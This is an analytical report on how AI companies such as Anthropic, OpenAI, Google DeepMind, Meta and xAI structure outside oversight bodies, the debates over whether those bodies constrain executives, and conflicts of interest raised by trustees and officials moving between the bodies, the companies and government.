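In April 2025, Google DeepMind described two internal review bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council assesses research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI principles. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led its work on responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, studies the risks of highly capable AI and recommends safety measures. Google DeepMind did not publish full membership lists for the councils.

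Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from advanced models, company bodies such as these two councils review and approve the response when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability. The councils' members probably know more about the models than any outside trustee could. But they work for the company they review, and the chief operating officer is responsible for both running the laboratory and helping to check it. If the councils objected to a release, more senior executives could overrule them, and the public might never hear of the disagreement.

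When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two sides agreed to set up an ethics board, but Google never published its membership. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking greater legal independence and that Google had turned them down. DeepMind appointed a panel of outside reviewers for its health division in 2016, and the panel published annual reports. The panel ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the division.

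### Google's advisory council of 2019

Google's best-known attempt at outside oversight lasted nine days. On 26 March 2019, the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times that year to advise it on hard questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google chose all the members and was free to reject their advice.

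The members included academics who studied AI, privacy and ethics, and William Burns, a former diplomat who ran the Carnegie Endowment at the time. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar held the same post when he later joined Anthropic's Trust. Google employees objected to another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative research institute the Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because of her ties to the military. Google had faced a staff revolt the year before over its work on AI for military drones.

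Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced within days that he would not serve. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for Google to remove James. Other people defended her place on the council, arguing that a company whose products affect everyone should hear from conservatives too. Google had published no procedure for resolving such disputes. Keeping James would have prolonged the fight with its staff, and removing her would have angered conservatives and shown that pressure could unseat a member. On 4 April the company dissolved the council, which had never met.

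James's opponents objected to the views she would bring to the job rather than to a conflict of interest. Gibbens's case was closer to a conflict of interest, since a company that sells drones could gain from Google's decisions about military work. Recusal rules might have dealt with Gibbens's business, but not with the dispute over which political views belonged on the council.

Google could have handled the announcement better, perhaps by first publishing its selection criteria and inviting comments on a longer list of candidates. The greater weakness was that the council had no independent legal existence and lasted only as long as Google was willing to keep it. A purpose trust would have survived the same dispute for longer because its members would have had terms of office and legal duties, though these sometimes protect badly chosen members too.

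### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, as Meta was then called, designed its Oversight Board to withstand this kind of pressure. The board decides whether particular posts should stay on Meta's platforms. Users who have lost an appeal within the company can bring cases to the board, and so can Meta. The board chooses which cases to hear, a panel of members prepares a decision, and a majority of the full board must approve it. Meta must carry out the decision on that post unless doing so could break the law. On wider policies, the board can only make recommendations, to which Meta must respond.

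Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and a limited liability company that the trust owns. Facebook put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and made it irrevocable, so it could not take the money back if it disliked a ruling. The company pays the board's members, employs their staff and rents their offices. The trustees approve the budget and look after the board's independence, but they don't decide cases. This arrangement protects members better than a salary from Meta would. Still, Facebook chose the first trustees, and the trust's money will eventually run out unless someone adds more. Meta added $150 million in 2022, and members who want the board to continue have some reason to care whether Meta will pay again.

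Facebook also had a large part in choosing the first members. It picked four co-chairs:

- Catalina Botero-Marino, a Colombian lawyer who had monitored freedom of expression for the Organization of American States
- Jamal Greene, a law professor at Columbia University
- Michael McConnell, a former US federal judge
- Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark

The co-chairs and Facebook then chose the other members together and announced the first 20 names in May 2020. Under the board's charter, members later took over selecting new colleagues, whom the trustees formally appoint. Anthropic's Trust began in much the same way. Members of Meta's board have more security than Anthropic's trustees, whose colleagues must renew them every year. Board members serve up to three three-year terms, and the board's trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for how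 they decide a case.

Despite this protection, the board has very little power over Meta as a company. It cannot appoint a director, dismiss the chief executive or delay an AI model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls a majority of the stockholder votes. If Meta trained a model that could help people build weapons, the board would have no say in its release, although it might later rule on a post made with it. A ruling on one post also has little effect on Meta. The board's independence is therefore not evidence that Meta, or anyone else, would accept equally independent people with authority over its main business.

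### xAI, and how the bodies compare

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has announced no trust, nonprofit parent or outside panel of this kind. It named the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched in 2023, but an individual adviser has no power over a company's board. xAI also started out as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024. Its directors therefore lost even the duty to balance profit against a stated public benefit.

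The table compares the existing bodies with Anthropic's Trust. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so it is unclear what rule it applies to directors' own shares.

| Body | Who appoints members | Who pays | Who can remove members | May members hold equity in the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company; Anthropic's board chose the first five | Anthropic, through a fixed fee | Fellow trustees can let a one-year term lapse | No |
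| OpenAI Foundation's board, including the Safety and Security Committee | Sitting Foundation directors | OpenAI Group supplies staff and resources; the Foundation also has its own assets, mostly Group shares | Fellow Foundation directors | No published rule for individuals; the Foundation itself held about 26% in October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's two internal councils | The company's management | Google, as the members' employer | The company's management | Yes; Alphabet shares are a normal part of executives' pay |
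| Meta's Oversight Board | The board's trustees, on the members' choice; Facebook and the co-chairs chose the first members | A trust that Meta funds | The trustees, for breaking the code of conduct | The charter forbids conflicts of interest in general terms |
| xAI | No comparable body | – | – | – |

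## Four views on whether these bodies constrain the company

People who have studied these bodies disagree about whether they can make a company give up money for its mission. Anthropic and its lawyers think a trust without shares can do so. Some critics doubt the trustees are independent enough. Others think the trustees' independence hardly matters, because founders, staff and stockholders can overrule them. Two legal scholars worry that such bodies may do too much. Most of the argument is about Anthropic's Trust, but nearly everyone also draws on the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

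### Trustees without shares can hold the company to its mission

Anthropic's case begins with people who do no business with the company. Customers and suppliers can ask for better terms, but the general public has no contract through which to charge an AI company for harm. Economists call such harms externalities, and pollution is the usual example. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that AI may create externalities of unprecedented size, and that laws and social norms had not caught up.

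The next premise is that directors respond to whoever can elect, remove and sue them, and becoming a public benefit corporation gives the public none of these powers. Anthropic therefore created what it calls "a different kind of stockholder", which gains nothing when the share price rises. If that stockholder chooses most of the board, most directors have a reason to consider the public as well as investors.

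Anthropic also believes that safety and commercial success seldom conflict, and Morley and colleagues attribute the same belief to its founders. Safety research needs the most advanced models, which are expensive to build. Anthropic also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe, and it can do this only if competitors take it seriously. The belief that conflicts are rare makes the trustees' job look manageable, since they would need to step in only for extreme events. The trustees are few and have other demanding jobs, so they could hardly keep up if safety and profit conflicted every week.

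The last premise is that a career in government or industry qualifies people to serve on an oversight body, because it teaches them to judge institutions and their leaders. Kahn reported that when the physicist Christopher Stubbs became a trustee, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised his experience leading large scientific projects across universities, government and national laboratories.

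Anthropic has presented the limits on the Trust's power as an advantage too. In late 2023, a spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it gained the right to elect most directors. Investors and clients were asking at the time whether OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

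Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, was less sure. She told TheWrap that the company wanted stability but that she could imagine a similar crisis there. She seems right, since a board can dismiss a chief executive and the trustees choose most of the board. Anthropic can't fully reassure both investors and the public on this point. If the Trust's directors could never remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei, investors would worry less, but the Trust would have little power over him.

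Anthropic does not claim to have proved any of this. It said in 2023 that it was not yet ready to offer the Trust as an example for other companies.

### Honest overseers can still go easy on the company

A trustee without shares has one less reason to favour profit, but this doesn't give her a reason to start an argument with the company. Critics who worry about capture think that several mild pressures push her the other way:

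- Insiders choose the first members and have a say in later ones, so they will tend to get people they expect to work with easily.
- Members and executives who move in the same circles find the same arguments reasonable, and an objection that an outsider would raise may never come up.
- A member who might want a job at the company, or another term, has a small reason to let a doubtful decision pass.
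- Each concession can be defensible by itself, even if together they leave the company free to do as it likes.

The full argument comes from the study of regulation, where scholars have long asked why agencies come to favour the industries they supervise. Writers on AI companies have made parts of it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, described Anthropic's five founding trustees as largely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. TheWrap noted that Anthropic's leaders were close to the same movement, and predicted that directors chosen by the Trust "won't easily forget those who nominated them and why they did it". The founding trustees might have felt the same about the company's board, which chose them.

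The chapter also discusses who will police the trustees. The company and the stockholders who can enforce the Trust in court might sue trustees who damaged the business, but presumably not trustees who allowed an unsafe and profitable strategy. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives trustees another reason to go easy on the company.

Research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe than in the United States, gives mixed guidance on how close overseers should be to the companies they oversee. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to protect the company's purpose from the pursuit of profit. But these companies also do well when the foundation's directors see themselves almost as owners. The chapter suggests that trustees with one-year terms may not have time to develop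 either loyalty to managers or a sense of ownership. That now looks doubtful for at least the chair, Shah, who has served for more than three years.

OpenAI's crisis complicates the argument about shared circles. TheWrap reported that some of the directors who removed Altman also had ties to effective altruism. If those ties had any effect, they probably made the directors more willing to act, because many people in the movement take AI's dangers very seriously. Shared beliefs can make overseers more independent of the chief executive even as they make them less independent of each other. The argument is also weaker at Anthropic than it was in 2023, because Shah is the only founding trustee left.

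### Founders, staff and stockholders have the last word

The trustees' backgrounds and motives matter less if other people can get rid of the Trust or make its decisions unworkable. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, made the legal version of this argument in 2024. Stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust without the trustees' consent by a supermajority, a vote well above half. Anthropic had not published how large that majority had to be. Trustees who knew about this power might avoid provoking the stockholders, who would then never need to use it. Stein-Perlman objected to the secrecy, but he thought the Trust's power should have limits, since somebody might have to step in if it collapsed or misbehaved.

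Mowshowitz, who read the October 2026 filing, concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely through their special share and could overrule the Trust with the employees' help. Dissolving the Trust takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the stockholder vote, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if trustees wanted to hold back a model for a few months of extra tests, for example, the founders and employees could ally against them and neutralise their control rights.

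Tallarita had already argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2023 that it would be hard for a creative governance structure to contain the profit motive. According to Board Agenda's (2023) summary of his article, a company that is serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. He applied to AI companies an idea that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift. If a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by abandoning a costly principle, a stockholder who likes the principle may still sell, because one person's shares will hardly change the outcome. Directors who want to keep control can anticipate this, so they abandon the principle first.

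Hart and Zingales suggested defences that take power from stockholders, such as unequal voting rights and boards like those of charitable foundations. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted defences of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies guarded against the wrong people. It uses "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. Start-ups have little cash, so they pay these people in shares. Ordinary employees have some reason to resist a single-minded pursuit of profit, which can hold down wages and eliminate jobs. Skilled AI researchers have little reason to fear either, and rising share prices can make them rich.

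OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last a week. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor and supplied its computing power. The employees also had money at stake. A sale of their shares that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, and outside investors were pulling out of such sales during the crisis. But the employees may have signed mostly out of loyalty to Altman, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that their account of the crisis is partly speculation.

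Anthropic's employees have even more to lose. NPR reported that the company's 5,300 employees together held about $232 billion in shares when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Tallarita expects the share price to react to safety decisions that hurt profits, giving investors a reason to pressure the company. But the listing may also weaken this pressure a little, because employees who have sold some of their shares have less to lose if the price falls.

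These writers agree that the trustees lack final authority but disagree about who has it, and the answer affects how worried the public should be. Founders may want what the trustees want. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected partners because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders had helped them delay, but that they felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time.

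Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. The trustees will seldom have to oppose him and the other founders unless the founders break that promise, in which case the trustees will have to oppose people who can help to dissolve the Trust.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. Today's trustees, or people they chose, will have picked the trustees who serve then. So the Trust's composition still matters, even if the founders can overrule it now.

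### Overseers answer to nobody who pays for their decisions

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both of Harvard, consider these bodies from the investors' side. They write that giving overseers power over a company's investors relies on three beliefs: that the company should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors cannot be trusted to do so, and that people who answer only to themselves can represent society. They mainly challenge the third. Investors can replace directors who lose money and can tie directors' pay to profits, but nobody has a comparable way to reward a trustee for benefiting humanity, because there is no agreed measure of success. If a trustee makes an expensive mistake, investors pay for it. Fried and Reiter call such overseers "agents without principals", meaning that they act on behalf of others but nobody can instruct or dismiss them.

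Fried and Reiter worry that overseers may do too much and harm both the investors and the mission, though they accept that overseers may also do too little. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company that the consumer goods group Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could override it to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel.

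Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the dispute led to lawsuits on two continents. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's itself was worth. In 2022 it gave the Israeli company everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had helped to bring about what they were trying to stop. (Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

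Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI. The directors who removed Altman nearly cost investors their entire investment, and most of those directors then lost their seats. Several researchers with a reputation for caring about safety later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

Both cases also fit the opposite argument, that overseers have too little power. Unilever overrode the Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's employees and investors forced its board to back down. Neither group of overseers got its way, so the cases can't show whether their decisions would have served the mission. They do show that an overseer can lose a great deal by starting a fight it cannot win. Two examples are weak evidence for a general rule, and Fried and Reiter allow that such bodies might work well for a long time. Their point about accountability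 doesn't depend on the examples, because trustees who are sincere but wrong can do serious damage, and somebody has to be able to correct them.

For that reason Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's when they wrote in May 2026. They called the stockholders' power to end the Trust a "kill switch" and expected it to discourage trustees from acting unreasonably. They thought stockholders would hesitate to use it when humanity was really at risk, partly because the public or the government might react. That partly answers Stein-Perlman by suggesting that the threat is weakest when the trustees have good reason to act.

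But under the terms NPR reported after the listing, the Trust can be dissolved only if all seven founders agree, so outside investors cannot do it alone. An investor who bought shares in November therefore has less protection against the trustees than Fried and Reiter described, and the trustees have more reason to worry about the founders than about outside investors.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that one careful company helps society much, because competitors without such a body will take up the profitable projects it drops. Anthropic expects competition to help, because other companies will copy its safety practices to keep up.

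### Where the four views agree

None of these writers argues that directors who answer only to ordinary stockholders would give up large profits for the public's sake. They agree that the trustees have no direct financial reason to want higher profits, but they disagree about the effect. Anthropic thinks it frees the trustees to consider the public. Critics who worry about capture think it means the trustees are influenced mainly by friendship and ambition, and Fried and Reiter think it gives them no reason to be careful with other people's money.

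Anthropic's lawyers (Morley and colleagues), Stein-Perlman, and Fried and Reiter all expected the stockholders' power over the Trust to restrain the trustees. Morley and colleagues call this power a "failsafe" that protects stockholders, and Fried and Reiter like it for much the same reason. Stein-Perlman worried about it because the Trust is supposed to be able to do things that stockholders dislike.

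Some of these views can be true together. Trustees could be too friendly with the executives and also too weak to stop them. They could also be too weak against the founders but too powerful in the eyes of outside investors, which may be the case at Anthropic since its listing. Anthropic's own view is harder to reconcile with the others because it requires trustees who are willing to oppose the company and able to make their decisions last.

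### The four questions that divide them

*Do job prospects sway overseers?* Anthropic wants trustees with experience in government and industry, and people with that experience usually have the widest choice of later jobs. If the hope of a job at the company makes trustees more lenient, the experience Anthropic chose them for also makes them riskier overseers. Otherwise, movement between the Trust and the company mostly transfers useful knowledge.

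The ban on trustees holding shares is Anthropic's clearest protection against conflicts of interest. It may not be enough, because fees, friendships and loyalty to a former employer could distort a trustee's judgement as much as shares could, and some of them are much harder to ban.

Who can override whom depends partly on the company's charter and its agreements with the Trust, and partly on who could damage the company by leaving. Even the number of directors the trustees picked is uncertain. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei in one of the Trust's four seats in April 2026 and Chris Liddell in a seat that common stockholders fill, whereas loops put Liddell in a Trust seat in October. If Fried and Reiter are right about April, the Trust's majority then included one of the executives it was supposed to help oversee.

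The most useful evidence on whether these bodies constrain the company comes from cases in which overseers and executives disagreed. Altman's removal was one such case, and the overseers lost. The restriction of Mythos is weaker evidence because the founders and the Trust agreed about it.

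## Who has moved between the oversight bodies, the companies and governments

Five of the nine people who have served as Anthropic trustees have left, and one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left for a senior job at the company. Another, Paul Christiano, went to a government institute that tests AI models and later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Former officials have also joined the companies' boards, including Chris Liddell at Anthropic and Paul Nakasone at OpenAI.

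### Cuéllar's move from the Trust to Anthropic

Cuéllar helped shape the rules for AI companies before he joined the oversight body of one. He co-led a 2025 study of the most advanced AI models for California with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The study informed SB 53, a state law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires developers with high revenues to report on their safety standards and on incidents. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, according to Business Standard. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

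Anthropic announced his appointment as a trustee on 21 January 2026, while he was still president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It was already public that he would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. In the announcement, he praised the "genuine commitment" of Anthropic's leaders to thinking about their work's effects on society.

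On 4 August, 195 days later, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei. He leads the company's policy work and its relations with governments around the world.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company wanted a consensus builder who knew both government and AI. Daniela Amodei said she could not think of anyone better prepared to work with governments and community groups. In Anthropic's announcement of the hire, Cuéllar said that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances, and that he saw no more consequential place to work on this.

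When Anthropic appointed a former California Supreme Court justice as its first global affairs chief, it needed help dealing with the US government. The Pentagon had blacklisted its technology after a dispute over military uses, and the company was fighting that decision in court. The Trump administration had also temporarily barred it from selling its two most advanced models to foreigners. On the day the appointment was announced, Anthropic and three competitors were due to meet White House officials, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief*.

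These are good reasons to hire a former judge who has worked for three presidents. They don't explain how a sitting trustee came to be the candidate, and Anthropic has said very little about that. In its announcement it said that Cuéllar had stepped down from the Trust to join the company, and that the Trust would choose a successor in the normal way. It left out:

- when he and the company first discussed the job, and who raised it
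- whether he told the other trustees, and whether he stayed out of the Trust's decisions once the talks had begun
- whether any rule required him to wait before taking the job, and if so, whether somebody waived it
- what Anthropic would pay him, and whether he would receive shares

Anthropic declined to make him available for an interview. The trust agreement, the most natural place for a rule on recusal or waiting periods, was still not public two months later.

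The timing of the talks matters because, while Cuéllar was a member, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board in April and Ben Bernanke as a trustee in July. The Trust had only three trustees for most of that time, so each had a lot of influence over its decisions.

Daniela Amodei's seat on the board may have depended on the Trust too. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board, and Fried and Reiter count Amodei as one of those directors. If they are right, Cuéllar and two colleagues had the power that spring to replace Amodei, who became Cuéllar's manager in August.

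If the job first came up in late July, after Narasimhan and Bernanke had been chosen, Cuéllar would have had a conflict of interest for a week or two, perhaps with no Trust decision to make. If it came up in March, he would already have had the conflict when he helped choose a director and a fellow trustee.

Some evidence supports the later date. His plan in January was to go to Stanford, and Anthropic's August announcement lists the directorship of the Stanford research centre among the posts he had held, so he may have started that job before changing his mind. But people sometimes discuss one job while preparing for another, and a statement from Anthropic giving the date of the first conversation would be stronger evidence.

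Early press coverage paid more attention to Anthropic's troubles in Washington than to the Trust. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, presented Cuéllar as a policy veteran joining the company when its relations with the government were badly strained. Business Standard's report quoted one outsider, Oren Cass, a friend of Cuéllar's and the founder of the conservative research group American Compass. Cass expected Cuéllar to be open-minded about the administration's positions. Nobody in the report objected to a trustee taking a job at the company.

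An obvious objection is that a trustee is supposed to be able to act against the executives' wishes, and this one went to work for an executive within seven months of his appointment. The public learned of the move only after it was settled. His financial position probably changed as well. Trustees own no Anthropic stock, as The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported from the company's prospectus, but employees can. By NPR's figures, Anthropic's employees held an average of about $44 million in shares when the company listed in November, though early employees presumably hold far more than a newcomer would.

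In Cuéllar's defence, Anthropic described him as leaving the Trust to join the company, not as holding both posts. He had spent much of his career moving between universities, courts and government, so another move is weak evidence that he joined the Trust with a job in mind. Anthropic, which has to comply with SB 53, may also behave better with one of the people behind that law among its senior staff. These points don't settle whether he should have withdrawn from a vote in April.

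### Christiano's moves between AI companies and government

Christiano left the Trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body that tested advanced AI models. He told TIME that he had resigned from the Trust before taking the post. Anthropic also said he left for the new job.

Because Christiano resigned from the Trust first, he never oversaw Anthropic for the Trust and for the government at the same time. In August 2024, however, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before their release. Christiano had been a trustee at Anthropic until that spring and had worked at OpenAI until 2021. An official with these ties might be lenient toward former colleagues, or might be harder on them to avoid seeming lenient.

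US ethics rules address part of this problem by telling federal employees to consider staying out of any matter that involves an organisation they served as a trustee in the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. The rules probably applied to Christiano's work on Anthropic's models, although a lawyer might argue that he had served only the Trust, not the company. These rules are public, but the trust agreement that governed Cuéllar's move was not available to anyone outside Anthropic.

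People also left the institute for the companies whose models it tested. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. She was never a trustee. Far more people have moved between governments and AI developers, as she did, than have passed through the Trust.

When Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he was also an adviser at a US government AI centre. If he has kept that role, he is working for both a company's oversight body and the government, which he avoided doing in 2024. An adviser usually has less authority than a head of AI safety, so the combination may be acceptable, but it would help to know whether he advises on OpenAI's models.

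Christiano has never gone straight from overseeing a company to working for its management, though a simple count of moves would make him look more conflicted than Cuéllar. He has worked for OpenAI, overseen Anthropic, tested AI models for the government and returned to OpenAI as an overseer. He joined the Foundation's board five years after leaving OpenAI's staff, and his public statement on joining did not endorse the company.

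### Matheny's exit over a possible conflict

Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, left the Trust in December 2023, a few months after it was set up. Anthropic said he left to avoid any conflicts of interest that might arise with RAND's policy work. By the OECD's definition this was a potential conflict, since Anthropic did not say that his two roles had already conflicted.

Matheny's roles as RAND's chief executive and an Anthropic trustee could have conflicted, because RAND advises governments, including on AI. Suppose its researchers recommended that every developer of advanced models pass expensive safety tests, which Anthropic could afford more easily than a small competitor. The recommendation might be sound, but a legislator would still want to know that Matheny helped to choose Anthropic's directors. As a trustee, he could also end up advising Anthropic on how to respond to a policy that RAND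 had proposed.

He would owe his judgement to two organisations, whether or not money was involved. He could have withdrawn from particular discussions at the Trust, but so much of its work involves AI policy that he might have missed a large part of it. Leaving removed the conflict completely, but the Trust lost one of its few trustees with a background in national security and technology.

Other trustees have run policy institutes without leaving for this reason. Cuéllar led Carnegie for roughly his first six months on the Trust, and Richard Fontaine, a trustee since 2025, runs the Center for a New American Security, which publishes research on AI and defence. RAND's work for the government may have created a more serious conflict than the other institutes' work did, or Matheny may have held himself to a stricter standard than the Trust asks of its members. Anthropic's one-sentence explanation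 is consistent with either possibility.

Matheny gave up his seat because his existing job might one day have caused a conflict of interest, and Anthropic said so publicly. Yet it did not mention conflicts of interest when Cuéllar left to work for the company itself.

### Former officials on the companies' boards

Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026. He had been White House deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term, and before that chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper. In Anthropic's announcement, Daniela Amodei said he had spent his career working across technology, public service and governance, and had helped organisations get them right when it mattered most.

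Two other explanations for his appointment seem plausible. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) noted that he played a key role in taking General Motors public, and Anthropic went public itself nine months after he joined. He also knew people around a president whose administration would soon cause the company considerable trouble. Anthropic gave neither as its reason, but a sensible board could have wanted him for both.

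Liddell's time in government can bias him in a different way from a trustee's hope of a job at Anthropic. If the Pentagon asked Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use, Liddell, who sits on the board's safety and risk committee, might give the request more weight than a director who had never worked in the White House, even if Anthropic's managers wanted to refuse. Loyalty to a former government employer can make an overseer more independent of the company and still distort his judgement. No public evidence shows that this has happened. Liddell had been out of the White House for about five years when he joined the board, long enough for many of his colleagues there to have moved on.

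Nakasone moved much more quickly. He led the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, until February 2024, and joined OpenAI's board that June. OpenAI said his cybersecurity experience would help it protect its systems and understand how AI could strengthen cyber defence. It also put him on its Safety and Security Committee.

Few people know more than Nakasone about how a hostile state might steal an AI model, and OpenAI's security failures in 2026 have made that knowledge look more valuable. But Edward Snowden, who leaked details of the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, said Nakasone's appointment was a reason never to trust OpenAI. He objected to what the company might do for the agency with its users' data. A narrower concern is that Nakasone might find it hard to oppose work for the Defense Department, which he had served for decades. In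 June 2025, the department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. No public evidence connects Nakasone to that award, and OpenAI has not said whether he stays out of decisions about military customers.

OpenAI's board had included former officials before him. Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, was a director from 2021 to 2023, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, served from 2023 to 2025.

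### What five departures can show

The Trust's departures are few enough to list in full.

| Trustee | Left the Trust | Reason given | Main post afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | December 2023 | To pre-empt possible conflicts with RAND's policy work | Chief executive of RAND, as before |
| Paul Christiano | April 2024 | A new government job | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
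| Kanika Bahl | January 2026 | Her term had ended | Chief executive and president of Evidence Action, as before |
| Zach Robinson | January 2026 | His term had ended | Chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as before |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | August 2026 | A job at Anthropic | Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |

One of the five, or 20%, joined the company. Someone who wants to know how often future trustees will do the same needs a range around that figure, because five people could easily give a misleading share by chance. The usual textbook method gives a range from −15% to 55%, and a negative share of trustees is impossible. The Wilson interval, a method that works better for small numbers, avoids this. For an observed share *p* among *n* people, its limits are

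(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 5, this comes to 0.33 ± 0.29, or about 4% to 62%.

The record is compatible both with a Trust whose members almost never go to work for Anthropic and with one whose members usually do. If each departing trustee had only a 5% chance of joining the company, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one such move in five departures. If the chance were 60%, there would be a 9% chance of one or none.

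Even the wide interval somewhat understates the uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the five departures were independent and had the same odds of leading to a job at Anthropic, but Bahl and Robinson left together, and Anthropic was far larger and richer when Cuéllar joined it than when Matheny stopped overseeing it in 2023. The estimate also depends on who is counted. Only Christiano and Cuéllar left the Trust for a new job, and one of the two joined Anthropic, which gives a share of 50% with a Wilson interval of about 10% to 90%.

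Narrowing the range to about ten percentage points either side of 20% would require roughly 60 departures, which would take about forty years at the rate since 2023. Researchers could add departures from OpenAI's nonprofit board, but its directors may sit on the company's board while they serve, so they face different choices. Reading the rules and asking when each job discussion began would be much quicker than waiting for more departures.

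Although it is only one case, Cuéllar's move showed in August 2026 that a trustee can move directly into Anthropic's management, which an outsider might reasonably have assumed the company would not allow. Either the Trust had no waiting period, or it had one too short to make much difference, or somebody made an exception for him. An exception would be the most worrying of these if the executives who wanted to hire him had a say in granting it.

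Cuéllar's case shows his successors that a seat on the Trust can lead directly to a senior post at Anthropic, though it doesn't show that he went easy on the company as a trustee or that anyone offered him the job as a reward. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the Trust's arrangements were designed to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. The ban on shares does that while they serve, but a trustee who hopes to follow Cuéllar may be thinking about the salary and shares that would come afterwards.

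## Whether the prospect of a later job changes an overseer's judgement

A trustee who would like a job at Anthropic could try to earn it by being agreeable or by being very good at oversight. Economists have looked for both kinds of behaviour among patent examiners, credit-rating analysts and government lawyers. People who later moved to industry often did better work than their colleagues, but several studies found that they were lenient towards the firm that hired them. A trustee oversees only one company, so leniency towards a future employer could affect all of her work.

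### Two ways to earn a later job

If companies hire people who have done them favours, or who can influence their former colleagues, an overseer has a reason to be lenient. Economists call this the rent-seeking or quid pro quo view. It doesn't require an actual deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) point out in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that an overseer may simply avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for an important favour.

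A job offer may work better than a bribe. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) describes a theory by De Chiara and Schwarz in which hiring a lenient regulator shows other regulators that the firm rewards leniency, because they can see the hire but not a secret payment.

If companies hire for expertise instead, an overseer has a reason to learn the job well and show her skill. For example, a government lawyer who wins large damages from a company shows law firms that she would be a strong hire. The economists Che and Salant each published a model of this incentive in 1995, and later writers call the idea the human capital view.

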